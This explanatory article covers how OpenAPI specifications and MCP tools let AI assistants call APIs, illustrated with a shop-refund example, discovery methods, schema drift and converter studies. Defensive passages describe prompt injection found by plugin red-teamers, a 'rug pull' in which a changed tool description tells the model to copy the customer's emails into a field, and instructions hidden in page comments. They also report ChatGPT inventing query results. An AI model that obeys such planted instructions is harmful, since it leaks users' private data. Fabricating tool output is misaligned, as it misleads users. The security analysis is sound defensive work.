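# Machine-readable API specifications as an interface for AI assistants

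## What an API specification is and how an assistant uses it

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that one program can send to another over a network. A shop's website, phone app and warehouse software might all use one API to look up orders and take payments. Each action that an API offers, such as reading an order or creating a refund, is called an operation. An API specification is a machine-readable file that lists an API's operations, their inputs and outputs, and how callers identify themselves. Programmers have used these files for years to generate documentation and code. Companies now also use them to let AI assistants read data and take actions in other people's systems. An assistant here means a language model together with its host program, the ordinary software that gives the model text to read and acts on what the model writes.

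Consumer assistants already work through accounts that their users connect. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the access a user gives them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from the same day, describes a dot that detects a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

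For example, a customer might ask an assistant to get a £40 refund on order 1042 from an online shop because part of the order arrived damaged.

### The shop's specification

The shop's API runs over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. An HTTP request has an address and a method, which is a verb such as GET (read), POST (submit) or DELETE. The request can also carry a body of data. The most widely used format for describing such APIs is OpenAPI. It grew out of Swagger, a format that the company SmartBear donated in 2015, according to the OpenAPI Initiative's *What is OpenAPI?*. The Initiative, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, has maintained OpenAPI since. An OpenAPI file is plain text written in JSON or YAML, two notations for nested data. It describes the data in requests and responses using JSON Schema, a standard for stating which fields and values structured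 data may contain.

Here is an excerpt from the invented shop's file, in YAML, where indentation shows what belongs to what:

```yaml
openapi: 3.1.1
info:
  title: Example Shop API
  version: "1.0"
servers:
  - url: /v1
paths:
  /orders/{orderId}:
    get:
      operationId: getOrder
      summary: Read one order
      parameters:
        - name: orderId
          in: path
          required: true
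          schema: { type: integer }
      responses:
        "200": { description: The order }
      security:
        - shopLogin: [orders:read]
  /orders/{orderId}/refunds:
    post:
      operationId: createRefund
      summary: Refund all or part of an order
      parameters:
        - name: orderId
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: integer }
      requestBody:
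        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              properties:
                amount:
                  type: integer
                  minimum: 1
                  description: Amount in pence
                reason:
                  type: string
                  enum: [damaged, not_received, other]
              required: [amount]
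              additionalProperties: false
      responses:
        "201": { description: Refund created }
      security:
        - shopLogin: [refunds:write]
  /customers/{customerId}:
    delete:
      operationId: deleteCustomer
      summary: Delete a customer and their records
      parameters:
        - name: customerId
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: integer }
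      responses:
        "204": { description: Customer deleted }
      security:
        - shopLogin: [customers:delete]
components:
  securitySchemes:
    shopLogin:
      type: oauth2
      # login addresses and the list of scopes follow here
```

The first line gives the version of the OpenAPI standard that the file follows. The main content is under `paths`, where each entry is an address. Curly braces mark a part of the address that the caller fills in, so order 1042 has the address `/orders/1042`. `servers` puts `/v1` in front of every path, which makes the full path `/v1/orders/1042`. An address and a method together define an operation, and `operationId` gives the operation a name, which must be unique within the file.

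The specification lists inputs under `parameters` if they go into the address and under `requestBody` if they are data sent with the request. The blocks under `schema` are written in JSON Schema. The one for refunds accepts an `amount`, a whole number of at least 1, and optionally a `reason` from a list of three; `additionalProperties: false` rules out any other field. The numbers under `responses` are HTTP status codes. 201 means the server has created something, and 204 means the request succeeded and the server has nothing to send back.

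The `security` lines give the scope a caller needs, which is the label for a permission, in this case `refunds:write`. A caller proves to the shop that it has this permission by sending an access token, a string that carries one or more scopes. The shop issues tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize a program to act for them at a service without giving it their password.

All of this constrains the form of a request and very little else. An amount of 400000 pence (£4,000) is as valid under the schema as 4000 (£40). The shop could add a fixed maximum, but a rule such as "no more than the customer paid for this order" depends on records in the shop's database, so the shop's own code has to enforce it. Likewise, the `security` line names the scope a caller needs, but only the shop's server can determine whether a particular token has it. The file doesn't cover whether this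 customer should get a refund or whether the assistant should be requesting one. The length of an operation's definition doesn't indicate how serious its effects are, since deleting a customer takes fewer lines than refunding one. A server can also behave differently from its specification. IBM's *What is OpenAPI?* calls the specification a contract "in spirit", an account of what an API should do.

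### How the request reaches the shop

The host program first gives the model a list of tools. A tool is an action available to the model, and its definition has a name, a text description and a schema for the inputs. Suppose the host program offers `getOrder` and `createRefund` but leaves out `deleteCustomer`, which isn't needed for a refund. It puts the two definitions in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything, along with the customer's message.

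The customer has not mentioned what the order cost, so a sensible first move is to look it up. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives values for its inputs:

```json
{"name": "getOrder", "arguments": {"orderId": 1042}}
```

The host program picks this out of the model's output and checks it. Does a tool of that name exist? Is `orderId` present, and is it an integer? If so, the host program looks up the method and address for `getOrder`, puts 1042 into the address, attaches the access token and sends a GET request to the shop. The shop returns the order as JSON. The host program copies the JSON into the context and runs the model again. Say that the order shows £65 paid and nothing refunded so far. The model now writes a second call:

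```json
{"name": "createRefund",
 "arguments": {"orderId": 1042, "amount": 4000, "reason": "damaged"}}
```

After the same checks, and perhaps a question to the customer ("Request £40 back on order 1042?"), the host program sends this:

```http
POST /v1/orders/1042/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount": 4000, "reason": "damaged"}
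```

The order number is now in the address and the other two values are in the body, as the specification requires. The token appears only in this request. The host program added it from its own storage, and the model never needs to see it. The shop's server then runs its own checks: the token must be valid and carry `refunds:write`, the order must belong to this customer, and at least £40 must remain to refund. If every check passes, the server creates the refund and returns status 201. The host program adds that result to the context, and the model writes a sentence telling the customer that the money is on its way.

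The model itself never sends anything to the shop. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the 2023 announcement of an early system of this kind, says that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", so some other process has to act on that text. The host program can therefore run ordinary code, such as a schema check or a confirmation button, before a call affects the shop's money. Without such code, it will send any well-formed call the model produces. The closing message to the customer is also only text. A model can write that a refund is on its way when the shop has refused it or when no request was sent, so the shop's own confirmation is better evidence than the assistant's.

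### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI introduced this arrangement to the public in ChatGPT on 23 March 2023 as plugins. To offer a plugin, a developer published an OpenAPI specification and a manifest. The manifest was a short JSON file containing a name and description for the model, another name and description for human readers, the type of login and the address of the specification. When a user switched a plugin on, ChatGPT added the plugin's documentation to the conversation context. The first dozen plugins came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart, Shopify and Zapier.

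A day later, Simon Willison (2023) published a working plugin for Datasette, his open-source software for putting databases online, and described it in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*. The plugin's specification had a single operation with two required inputs. `sql` took a database query as a string, and `_shape` had only one permitted value. When Willison asked which Datasette plugins were the most popular, ChatGPT wrote a query that sorted them by their stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, then turned the five resulting rows into a readable answer.

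The experiment also showed the limits of a schema. ChatGPT kept trying PRAGMA commands, which Datasette does not support. These commands are valid strings, so the schema allowed them, and Willison repeated the prohibition in the plugin's description. A couple of times, ChatGPT also invented answers after looking up the data. Willison suspected that it was silently truncating long results and making up the rest. His notes show that a valid call and a successful response can still lead to a wrong answer, but they are one developer's notes on a preview, with a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and they don't include a failure rate.

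Before the launch, OpenAI's red-teamers, whose job was to attack the system, had found more serious problems. Plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection, in which text in the material a model reads gets it to follow someone other than its user or operator. They could also send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information that users sent to them. As one precaution, OpenAI limited its own web-browsing plugin to GET requests, which prevented it from submitting forms. The company acknowledged that this reduced the risks but did not eliminate them. A GET request changes nothing on a server that follows the HTTP standard, but private data can still be sent out in its URL.

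In the same announcement OpenAI described its plugin format as an early attempt and predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI. Its own format did not become one. Users could start no new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. The reason seems to have been commercial. Developers had built thousands of plugins, Gizmodo reported, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that they lacked "product market fit". OpenAI steered developers towards GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could also call APIs, so the closure is poor evidence against specifications as such. (OpenAI has since revived the word: OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch post for Dots, advertises connections to more than 4,000 apps through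 a "plugin" ecosystem.)

The open standard came from a competitor, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Anthropic created it because, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection. MCP gives services one common way to list their tools to assistants and receive their calls. A program that offers tools in this way is an MCP server, and the part of the host program that talks to it is the client. As Willison explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), the servers in the first version were processes that the Claude desktop app ran and exchanged messages with directly. Servers that assistants reach over the internet came later.

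In the shop example, an MCP server sits between the client and the shop's API. The client requests the server's list of tools with a `tools/list` message. When the model has written a call, the client forwards it in a `tools/call` message, and the MCP server now builds the HTTP request to the shop's API and passes the response back. According to the Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* (2026) page, servers must validate all tool inputs, while clients "should" show the inputs to the user and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation that permits exceptions, so a client that sends the £40 request without asking for confirmation may still conform.

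The same page distinguishes two types of error. The model can seldom repair a protocol error, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error occurs during the attempt itself, for example because a date is in the wrong format or the business refuses the request. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This is useful for a mistyped date. But if the shop replies that only £35 remains refundable, the model would do better to check with the customer before requesting £35, because that changes what the customer asked for.

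OpenAI also adopted MCP, using it as the basis for its Apps SDK, a kit for building services into ChatGPT, as The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents* reported in October 2025. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The download figure counts copies of software, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the tools.

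The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how the messages travel. Until then a client opened with a handshake, and a server could keep a session, a memory of what had passed on that connection. The release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced the end of both. Every request now carries the protocol version, the identity of the client and the client's capabilities, so that any copy of a server can answer it without knowing what came before. With its login header left out, the refund call looks like this:

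```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.shop.example
Mcp-Name: createRefund
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "createRefund",
   "arguments": {"orderId": 1042, "amount": 4000, "reason": "damaged"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
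       {"name": "example-assistant", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The main motive for the change was to let operators spread requests over many machines without shared storage. A server that needs to connect one call with the next, as with a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, and the model has the extra task of copying it into later calls. For servers that require a login, the specification warns that having an identifier does not give the caller permission to use it. The server should check that permission on every call. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the identifier of another customer's basket could open that basket.

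### An operation and its tool side by side

An MCP tool definition has much the same parts as an OpenAPI operation. It must have a name and an input schema, also written in JSON Schema. It normally has a description and may also have an output schema. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) shows the operation for searching repositories (collections of code) in GitHub's OpenAPI file alongside the matching tool in GitHub's official MCP server.

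| | OpenAPI operation | MCP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | `GET /search/repositories` | `search_repositories` |
| Search text | `q`, string, required | `query`, string, required |
| Sort by | `sort`: stars, forks, help-wanted-issues or updated | `sort`: the same four values |
| Direction | `order`: desc or asc | `order`: the same two values |
| Position of inputs | `in: query`, meaning in the address | absent |
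| Effect | implied by GET | `ReadOnlyHint: true` |

Types and permitted values carry over unchanged from the API specification to the tool definition. For their repository search tool, GitHub's developers renamed the `q` parameter to `query`, presumably because a model, like a person, can interpret a whole word more easily. They also wrote a one-line description for the model: "Find GitHub repositories by name, description, or topics."

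The tool definition no longer includes the HTTP method and address. These are now in the tool's handler, the code that runs when a call arrives, which in this case calls GitHub's existing API. The model therefore chooses among names and descriptions without seeing the resulting HTTP request. In the shop's file, the operation that removes a customer is marked with the word `delete`. A tool definition has to convey the operation's effect through its name, its description or an annotation like `ReadOnlyHint`, and under the MCP specification clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server they trust. A badly chosen name therefore matters more here than it would for a programmer with the whole specification open.

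The resemblance is close enough that software can generate many tools from a specification automatically. Mastouri and colleagues traced the code of 116 official MCP servers from companies that publish a REST API, and found that in 88.6% of them some or all of the tools called that API. REST is the usual style of HTTP API, in which addresses stand for things such as orders and methods act on them. The researchers had excluded 114 of 279 repositories for lacking such an API, so the share among all MCP servers could well be lower.

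## How assistants find a specification and learn that it has changed

Before an assistant can request the £40 refund, its host program needs the address of the shop's interface and a description of the operations it offers. A person often supplies the address by picking the shop from a list in the assistant's settings or pasting in a link. Several methods automate more of this, and each relies on a different party to vouch that the description is genuine.

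### Fixed addresses and registries

The simplest method is to put a file at a predictable address, by convention under `/.well-known/` on a domain. ChatGPT looked for a plugin's manifest at `/.well-known/ai-plugin.json` and followed the link in it to the OpenAPI file, so it needed only the domain name to find the specification. The manifest lost its purpose when OpenAI closed plugins.

The API catalog is a more general version of the idea. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defined it in RFC 9727 in June 2025. A service puts a list of links at `/.well-known/api-catalog`, and the shop's might look like this:

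```json
{"linkset": [{
  "anchor": "https://api.shop.example/v1",
  "service-desc": [{
    "href": "https://api.shop.example/openapi.yaml",
    "type": "application/yaml"}]}]}
```

`anchor` is the address of the API, and `service-desc` marks a link to a machine-readable description. The catalog doesn't list the API's operations, so a program still has to fetch the OpenAPI file.

Trust in a file of this kind depends on the domain that serves it. The file travels over HTTPS, and the certificate shows that whoever answered controls `shop.example`, but not that this is the shop where the customer bought something. A fraudster who registers a similar name can get an equally valid certificate. It is unclear how many services publish a catalog. MCP clients can work without one, so a shop gains little from publishing one until host programs start looking for catalogs.

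A registry instead collects entries from many services in one place. The MCP project opened its official MCP Registry as a preview in September 2025. An entry gives a server's name, description and version, and either its web address or the software package that contains it. Names start with a domain written backwards, so the shop could publish `example.shop/refunds` after proving that it controls `shop.example`, either by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. Developers without a domain can use a GitHub account, and their servers' names then start with `io.github.` and the account name.

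This procedure protects only names. A stranger cannot publish under `example.shop`, but can publish `io.github.stranger/shop-refunds`. That name correctly identifies the publisher, but the shop may not know the server exists. An entry also does not show that anyone uses the server. Companies that make assistants also run their own directories, as Anthropic does for Claude, and decide which servers to list. For consumers, that decision probably matters more than the official registry.

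### Live listings and tools on web pages

Once a client has the address of an MCP server, it can ask the server what it offers. The July 2026 revision added a request called `server/discover`, which returns the server's protocol versions, capabilities and identity. Every server must support it, but clients are free to skip it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The tool definitions themselves come from `tools/list`. Here is the shop's response, cut down to one tool:

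```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "tools": [{
   "name": "createRefund",
   "description": "Refund all or part of an order. Amount in pence.",
   "inputSchema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "orderId": {"type": "integer"},
       "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
       "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "not_received", "other"]}},
     "required": ["orderId", "amount"]}}],
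 "ttlMs": 300000,
 "cacheScope": "private"}
```

`ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client can treat its copy as fresh, in this case five minutes. The value `private` means that shared machines between the client and server should not keep a copy for other users. Those users may need a different list, because its contents can depend on the access token. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so a customer without `refunds:write` might never see `createRefund`.

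The certificate for the server's address is again the evidence of origin. A server's name for itself is weak evidence because two servers can use the same one, and the specification advises clients not to rely on it to tell servers apart. Live listing nevertheless has the clearest signs of use of any method in 2026. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, said in the Model Context Protocol release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries at Honeycomb each month, though this is one supplier's figure from a promotional quote.

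WebMCP, a proposed web standard, does without a separate server. The shop's web page declares tools to the browser, and an assistant in the browser can call them. According to PPC Land (2026), a developer can declare either JavaScript functions or HTML forms with extra annotations. In JavaScript, the refund tool might look like this:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "createRefund",
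  description: "Refund all or part of an order. Amount in pence.",
  inputSchema: refundSchema,
  execute: async (input) => submitRefund(input)
});
```

`submitRefund` stands for code that the page's refund button already uses. If the customer is logged in to the shop, the call can run in that session.

The browser can identify the site that served the page, so the site's owner vouches for the tools. But a page often contains material from other companies. According to the guide *Chrome WebMCP*, a frame from another site needs permission to use WebMCP, whereas a supplier's script that the shop loads directly into its page runs as part of the page. Manic (2026) warned in *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents* that comments by the shop's users can also contain instructions that an agent cannot distinguish from the shop's own.

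WebMCP remains an experiment. Chrome opened a public trial with version 149 that lets sites that sign up use the feature with real visitors. AgentReady (2026) reported that in mid-2026 only Google's Gemini in Chrome called WebMCP tools. Web Platform DX's browser-support page, *document.modelContext*, shows that no browser turns the feature on by default and that at least one browser maker has taken a negative position on it. Early adopters have already had to rewrite code. According to MCP Playground Online, the designers removed two of the original functions in March 2026 and moved the interface from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext` in July. In its October documentation, Chrome for Developers (2026) still described WebMCP as "subject to change in the future".

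### When the shop changes the refund operation

The shop's own API can change too. Suppose that on Monday the shop makes the optional `reason` field compulsory:

```diff
- required: [amount]
+ required: [amount, reason]
```

If the software that produces the tools reads the specification at run time, it picks up the change automatically. The next copy of the definition lists `reason` as required, the host program's schema check stops any call without it, and the model picks `damaged` from the customer's message. A client can go on using its old copy until the five minutes are up, but it can learn of the change sooner by opening a `subscriptions/listen` stream, on which the server should announce changes to its list of tools. A conversation that began before the change may also have the old definition in its context, and the host program has to replace it there.

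Now suppose a developer generated the MCP server from the specification last month. `tools/list` still returns last month's definition, with a fresh five-minute lifetime, and the server sends no announcement because its list hasn't changed. The listing is up to date with the MCP server but not with the API behind it, so the definition the model receives still lists `reason` as optional. Calls that include a reason succeed, as the call for order 1042 would, and the shop rejects the rest. A developer who tests the tool with one refund could easily miss the fault. If the MCP server passes on the shop's message that a reason is missing, the model can add it and try again, since the old schema already has the field. A bare "request failed" gives the model much less information for correcting the call.

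A developer who wrote the tool by hand may have left out `reason` to keep things simple. In that case every refund fails from Monday. The model may learn from the error message what is missing, but the tool has no input for it, and a strict schema check will reject a call that adds one, so the developer has to fix the problem. A quick fix is to have the handler send `other` every time, but the shop's records will then show a reason that no customer gave. Hand-written tools do have an advantage for other changes. If the shop only moved refunds to a new path, the developer would edit the handler and the model would see no difference.

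Unlike these failures, a change in a field's meaning may not produce an error. If the shop switched amounts from pounds to pence on Monday, an outdated tool would still send 40 for £40. The new schema would accept the number, the customer would receive 40p, and the API would return a success status.

Programmers call this mismatch drift, and the usual protection is versioning. The shop can leave `/v1` as it is, put the stricter operation under `/v2`, and announce a date for closing `/v1`. OpenAPI has a `deprecated` flag for operations that are being phased out, and an HTTP response can give the closing date in a `Sunset` header. Both help only if a program or person checks them. MCP keeps its own deprecated features for at least twelve months, but that policy doesn't cover the tools on a particular server. A tool definition also has no field for a version number, so a client has to compare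 the old definition of `createRefund` with the new one to tell whether it has changed.

A comparison between versions of a specification has to include the wording of the descriptions. Ordinary programs don't use this text, so API developers don't usually count a new description as a breaking change. But a model relies on it, so a new sentence can change what the assistant does even if the schema stays the same.

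### Changes after the user has approved a tool

An attacker can exploit this if the host program requests approval only when the customer first connects a service. The approval covers the tool definitions as they stood that day, but MCP allows a server's list to change over time. A dishonest operator, or an intruder who has taken over the server, can wait for the approval and then rewrite a tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. The new `createRefund` might accept any text as the `reason`, and its description might include an instruction to copy the customer's latest emails into that field. The customer may notice nothing because the tool's name is the same.

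One remedy is for the host program to store a hash of each definition at the moment of approval. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. Whenever the host program receives a list of tools, it makes this check on each:

```python
key = (server_address, tool["name"])
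fingerprint = sha256(canonical_json(tool))

if approved_hash.get(key) != fingerprint:
    withhold(tool)
    ask_user(old=approved_copy.get(key), new=tool)
```

`canonical_json` puts the fields in a standard order with standard spacing, because two copies of a definition can have the same meaning but different layouts. The hash should cover the description, the schemas and the annotations as well as the name. The host program also needs the full text of the old definition, since comparing hashes shows that something changed but not what. It should hash each tool separately, because a hash of the whole list would change whenever a customer granted or withdrew a scope.

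The check doesn't detect a description that was misleading from the start. It also doesn't cover the handler, so an operator can leave the description of `createRefund` unchanged and alter the code behind it to send a copy of each order elsewhere.

The main drawback is how often the user must be asked for approval. A user with ten connected services that each revise a tool every two weeks would get about five approval requests a week, nearly all of them for corrected spelling or a new optional field. People who see that many harmless requests are likely to approve the dangerous one too. The host program could accept small changes on its own, but it can't easily tell harmless wording from harmful wording, and a rug pull may consist of one new sentence. Changes to icons are safer to accept automatically.

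Ignoring the update and keeping the approved definition doesn't solve the problem either, because the assistant's refunds would fail whenever the model left out the reason. For most people, it is probably better to have a company's IT department or a directory's operator review each update once for all users. Until that review is done, though, the tool stays unavailable or out of date.

### Why services publish an interface or refuse access

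All of this assumes that a shop wants assistants to call its API. Retailers that do are hoping for sales, but the evidence so far is thin. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that users of Walmart's assistant Sparky spent 35% more per order than the average customer. But Sparky's users may already have been bigger spenders, and Sparky is Walmart's own product, so the figure is poor evidence about outside assistants. Emarketer, a research firm, found that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 393% in a year, while the consultancy Bain put AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Michael Fiddelke, the chief executive of Target, conceded that sales through assistants were small but wanted the company "to be at the forefront" of any change.

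Another reason is that an API gives the shop control over which operations exist and which scopes each caller gets. An assistant that clicks through the website in the customer's account can attempt anything the customer could do there. Sites often block such assistants, sometimes by accident because security software misclassifies them as scrapers (programs that copy a site's content in bulk), as Parvez (2026) explained in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. American Express seems to be steering customers away from agents that use the website and towards agents that use an API. In November it warned customers that agents which sign in with their credentials may lose access, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). That month, OpenAI introduced a wallet that connects to American Express and lets agents pay within limits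 the customer sets.

Retailers that refuse assistants also have money at stake. Goswami (2026) argued in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Amazon wants to keep human attention, which it can sell to advertisers and use to pitch add-on purchases. Shopify, by contrast, welcomed Meta's Muse assistant. Amazon's stated reasons for blocking Muse in September were security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, and these are compatible with Goswami's account. Poor purchases are another worry. When Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. The Information reported that Amazon's own Buy for Me feature uses an agent to complete purchases on other retailers' sites, so Amazon doesn't object to shopping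 agents as such.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, on 4 November 2025 over the Assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon from inside the customer's account. Amazon had set up a technical barrier against the Assistant in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's report on the complaint. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud, in particular for not disclosing when the Assistant rather than a person was shopping. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying", as Insurance Journal reported in *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025).

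On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts for the duration of the case, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even where the customer had agreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put that order on hold and then threw it out on 4 August. The law firm Cooley explains the appeals court's reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the page. Because only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the federal anti-hacking law, and that the claim under California's equivalent would probably fail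 too.

The appeals court that ended Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent considered two statutes, on the preliminary record of one case, and left open claims based on Amazon's terms of service. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. On 10 September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

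The ruling may offer less protection to an assistant that calls an API from its maker's own servers, because the judges noted that direct communication between an AI company's servers and a website could change the outcome. A shop that doesn't want such calls can more simply refuse to issue an access token. The assistant might then try the shop's website. The ruling makes a hacking claim harder there, but it doesn't require the shop to let the assistant in. Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks after losing the appeal and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

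## How a specification is converted into tools

To let assistants use an API, a developer has to turn its specification into tools, either by writing them one at a time or by running a converter, a program that reads the OpenAPI file and produces an MCP server. Mastouri and colleagues built a converter called AutoMCP and tested it on 77 real APIs, which makes their study the best evidence so far on how much can be built from a specification without hand-written code.

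### The steps of a conversion

In its basic form, AutoMCP goes through the file once, without calling the API or a language model. In outline, it works like this:

```python
spec = load(file)               # YAML or JSON becomes nested data
spec = unify_version(spec)      # OpenAPI 2 and 3 differ in layout
spec = inline_references(spec)  # replace each pointer with its target
logins = read_security(spec)    # API key, token, OAuth and so on
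write_env_template(logins)      # blank lines for the credentials

for path, method, operation in operations(spec):
    inputs = collect_inputs(operation)     # address, headers and body
    tool = define_tool(operation, inputs)  # what the model reads
    handler = write_handler(path, method, inputs, logins)
    register(tool, handler)
```

The version matters because OpenAPI 2 spreads the server's address over three fields, while version 3 puts it under `servers`. AutoMCP reads both. Marmelab's *Creating an MCP Server from OpenAPI Documentation* (2026) reports that FastMCP, a Python library with its own converter, rejected the version 2 file of the database service Supabase until a developer translated it with a separate program. IBM's agent-building product, watsonx Orchestrate, is stricter. It accepts only version 3.0 files with exactly one server address, and it requires an `operationId`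 and a description for every operation. The example shop's file is valid OpenAPI, but watsonx Orchestrate would reject it because it follows version 3.1.1 and has summaries instead of descriptions.

References are pointers from one part of the file to another. If several of the shop's operations take an order number, the shop can define it once under `components` and point to it with `$ref`. The refund operation would then look like this before conversion:

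```yaml
/orders/{orderId}/refunds:
  post:
    operationId: createRefund
    summary: Refund all or part of an order
    parameters:
      - $ref: "#/components/parameters/orderId"
    requestBody:
      required: true
      content:
        application/json:
          schema: { $ref: "#/components/schemas/Refund" }
    responses:
      "201": { description: Refund created }
    security:
      - shopLogin: [refunds:write]
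```

The model receives the tool definition without the rest of the file, so AutoMCP replaces each pointer with a copy of its target. A definition can point to itself, as when a product category contains other categories, and a converter must detect this or it will copy forever.

Next, AutoMCP identifies the API's login methods and writes a settings file with an empty line for each credential. If the API uses OAuth, it also generates a small login program that obtains the access token and stores it in that file. A person only has to supply the credentials.

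The loop then produces two things for every operation. The first is the tool definition:

```json
{"name": "createRefund",
 "description": "Refund all or part of an order",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "orderId": {"type": "integer"},
     "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1,
                "description": "Amount in pence"},
     "reason": {"type": "string",
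                "enum": ["damaged", "not_received", "other"]}},
   "required": ["orderId", "amount"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

The second is the handler, simplified here:

```python
BASE_URL = "/v1"                      # first entry under servers
TOKEN = os.environ["SHOPLOGIN_TOKEN"] # from the settings file

def createRefund(orderId, amount, reason=None):
    body = {"amount": amount}
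    if reason is not None:
        body["reason"] = reason
    response = requests.post(
        f"{BASE_URL}/orders/{orderId}/refunds",
        json=body,
        headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {TOKEN}"})
    return {"status": response.status_code, "body": response.json()}
```

The model gets one flat list of three inputs, which the handler sorts back into the address and the body. The tool definition omits the scope `refunds:write`. Its description is the shop's old summary, seven words written for programmers. The summary leaves unclear whether the refund is immediate or needs staff approval, because the specification never covered that.

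Flattening can also lose rules. Suppose the shop gives refunds to a card or as a gift voucher, and a voucher needs an email address. OpenAPI can describe these as two variants with different required fields. FastMCP merges such variants into one list of fields and makes the fields of each variant optional, because models fill in flat lists most reliably. A voucher request with no email address then passes the converter's check, so the shop's server has to reject it.

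### How many of the generated tools work

The 77 APIs had 8,890 operations. Mastouri and colleagues tested a varied sample of 2,190, leaving out any that needed a paid subscription or an account they couldn't get. They ran each tool through Claude. A tool passed if Claude could load it, the API returned a success status and the action had actually taken place. After a call that changed something, the tester read the data back to confirm the change. A second tester repeated a tenth of the trials and almost always reached the same verdict.

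Of the 2,190 tools, 1,666 (76%) worked. In 59 of the 77 APIs, every sampled tool worked. All 524 failures came from the other 18, and in 15 of those no sampled tool worked. The payment company Stripe accounted for 151 failures and GitHub for 81. Without those two APIs, the success rate would have been 85%. A developer who converts a specification is likely to find that either nearly all of its tools work or almost none do, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to any one API.

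All five causes of failure were mismatches between the specification and the way the server behaves.

| Cause | APIs | Sampled tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login details missing or wrong | 8 | 416 | Apaleo's file lacks the address that issues tokens |
| Unusable server address | 7 | 149 | ADP's file has the placeholder `{{service-root}}` |
| Required header or token prefix not in the file | 5 | 121 | Notion's file omits the `Notion-Version` header |
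| Operation marked public but the server wants a login | 2 | 24 | Notion's operation for reading a page |
| Wrong type for an input | 1 | 4 | GitLab's file gives a project's identifier as an integer, but the API expects a string |

Some APIs had more than one defect, so the columns add up to more than 18 and 524. (The paper's totals also differ from its results for individual APIs by up to 14 tools, too few to affect the conclusions.)

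GitHub's API specification lacked the block that describes how callers log in, a gap GitHub lists as a known limitation. Without that block, AutoMCP could not determine how to attach a token, so all 81 sampled tools failed. In the 2025 version of their study, Mastouri and colleagues added the block by hand, in 23 lines, and all 81 worked.

The example shop has a defect from the table too. Its file gives the server's address as `/v1`, and the converter copied that into the handler. OpenAPI allows such a relative address, because a program that downloads the file from the shop's site can tell which host it came from. A converter working from a saved copy can't, so the refund handler has nowhere to send its request. The repair is one line:

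```diff
 servers:
-  - url: /v1
+  - url: https://api.shop.example/v1
```

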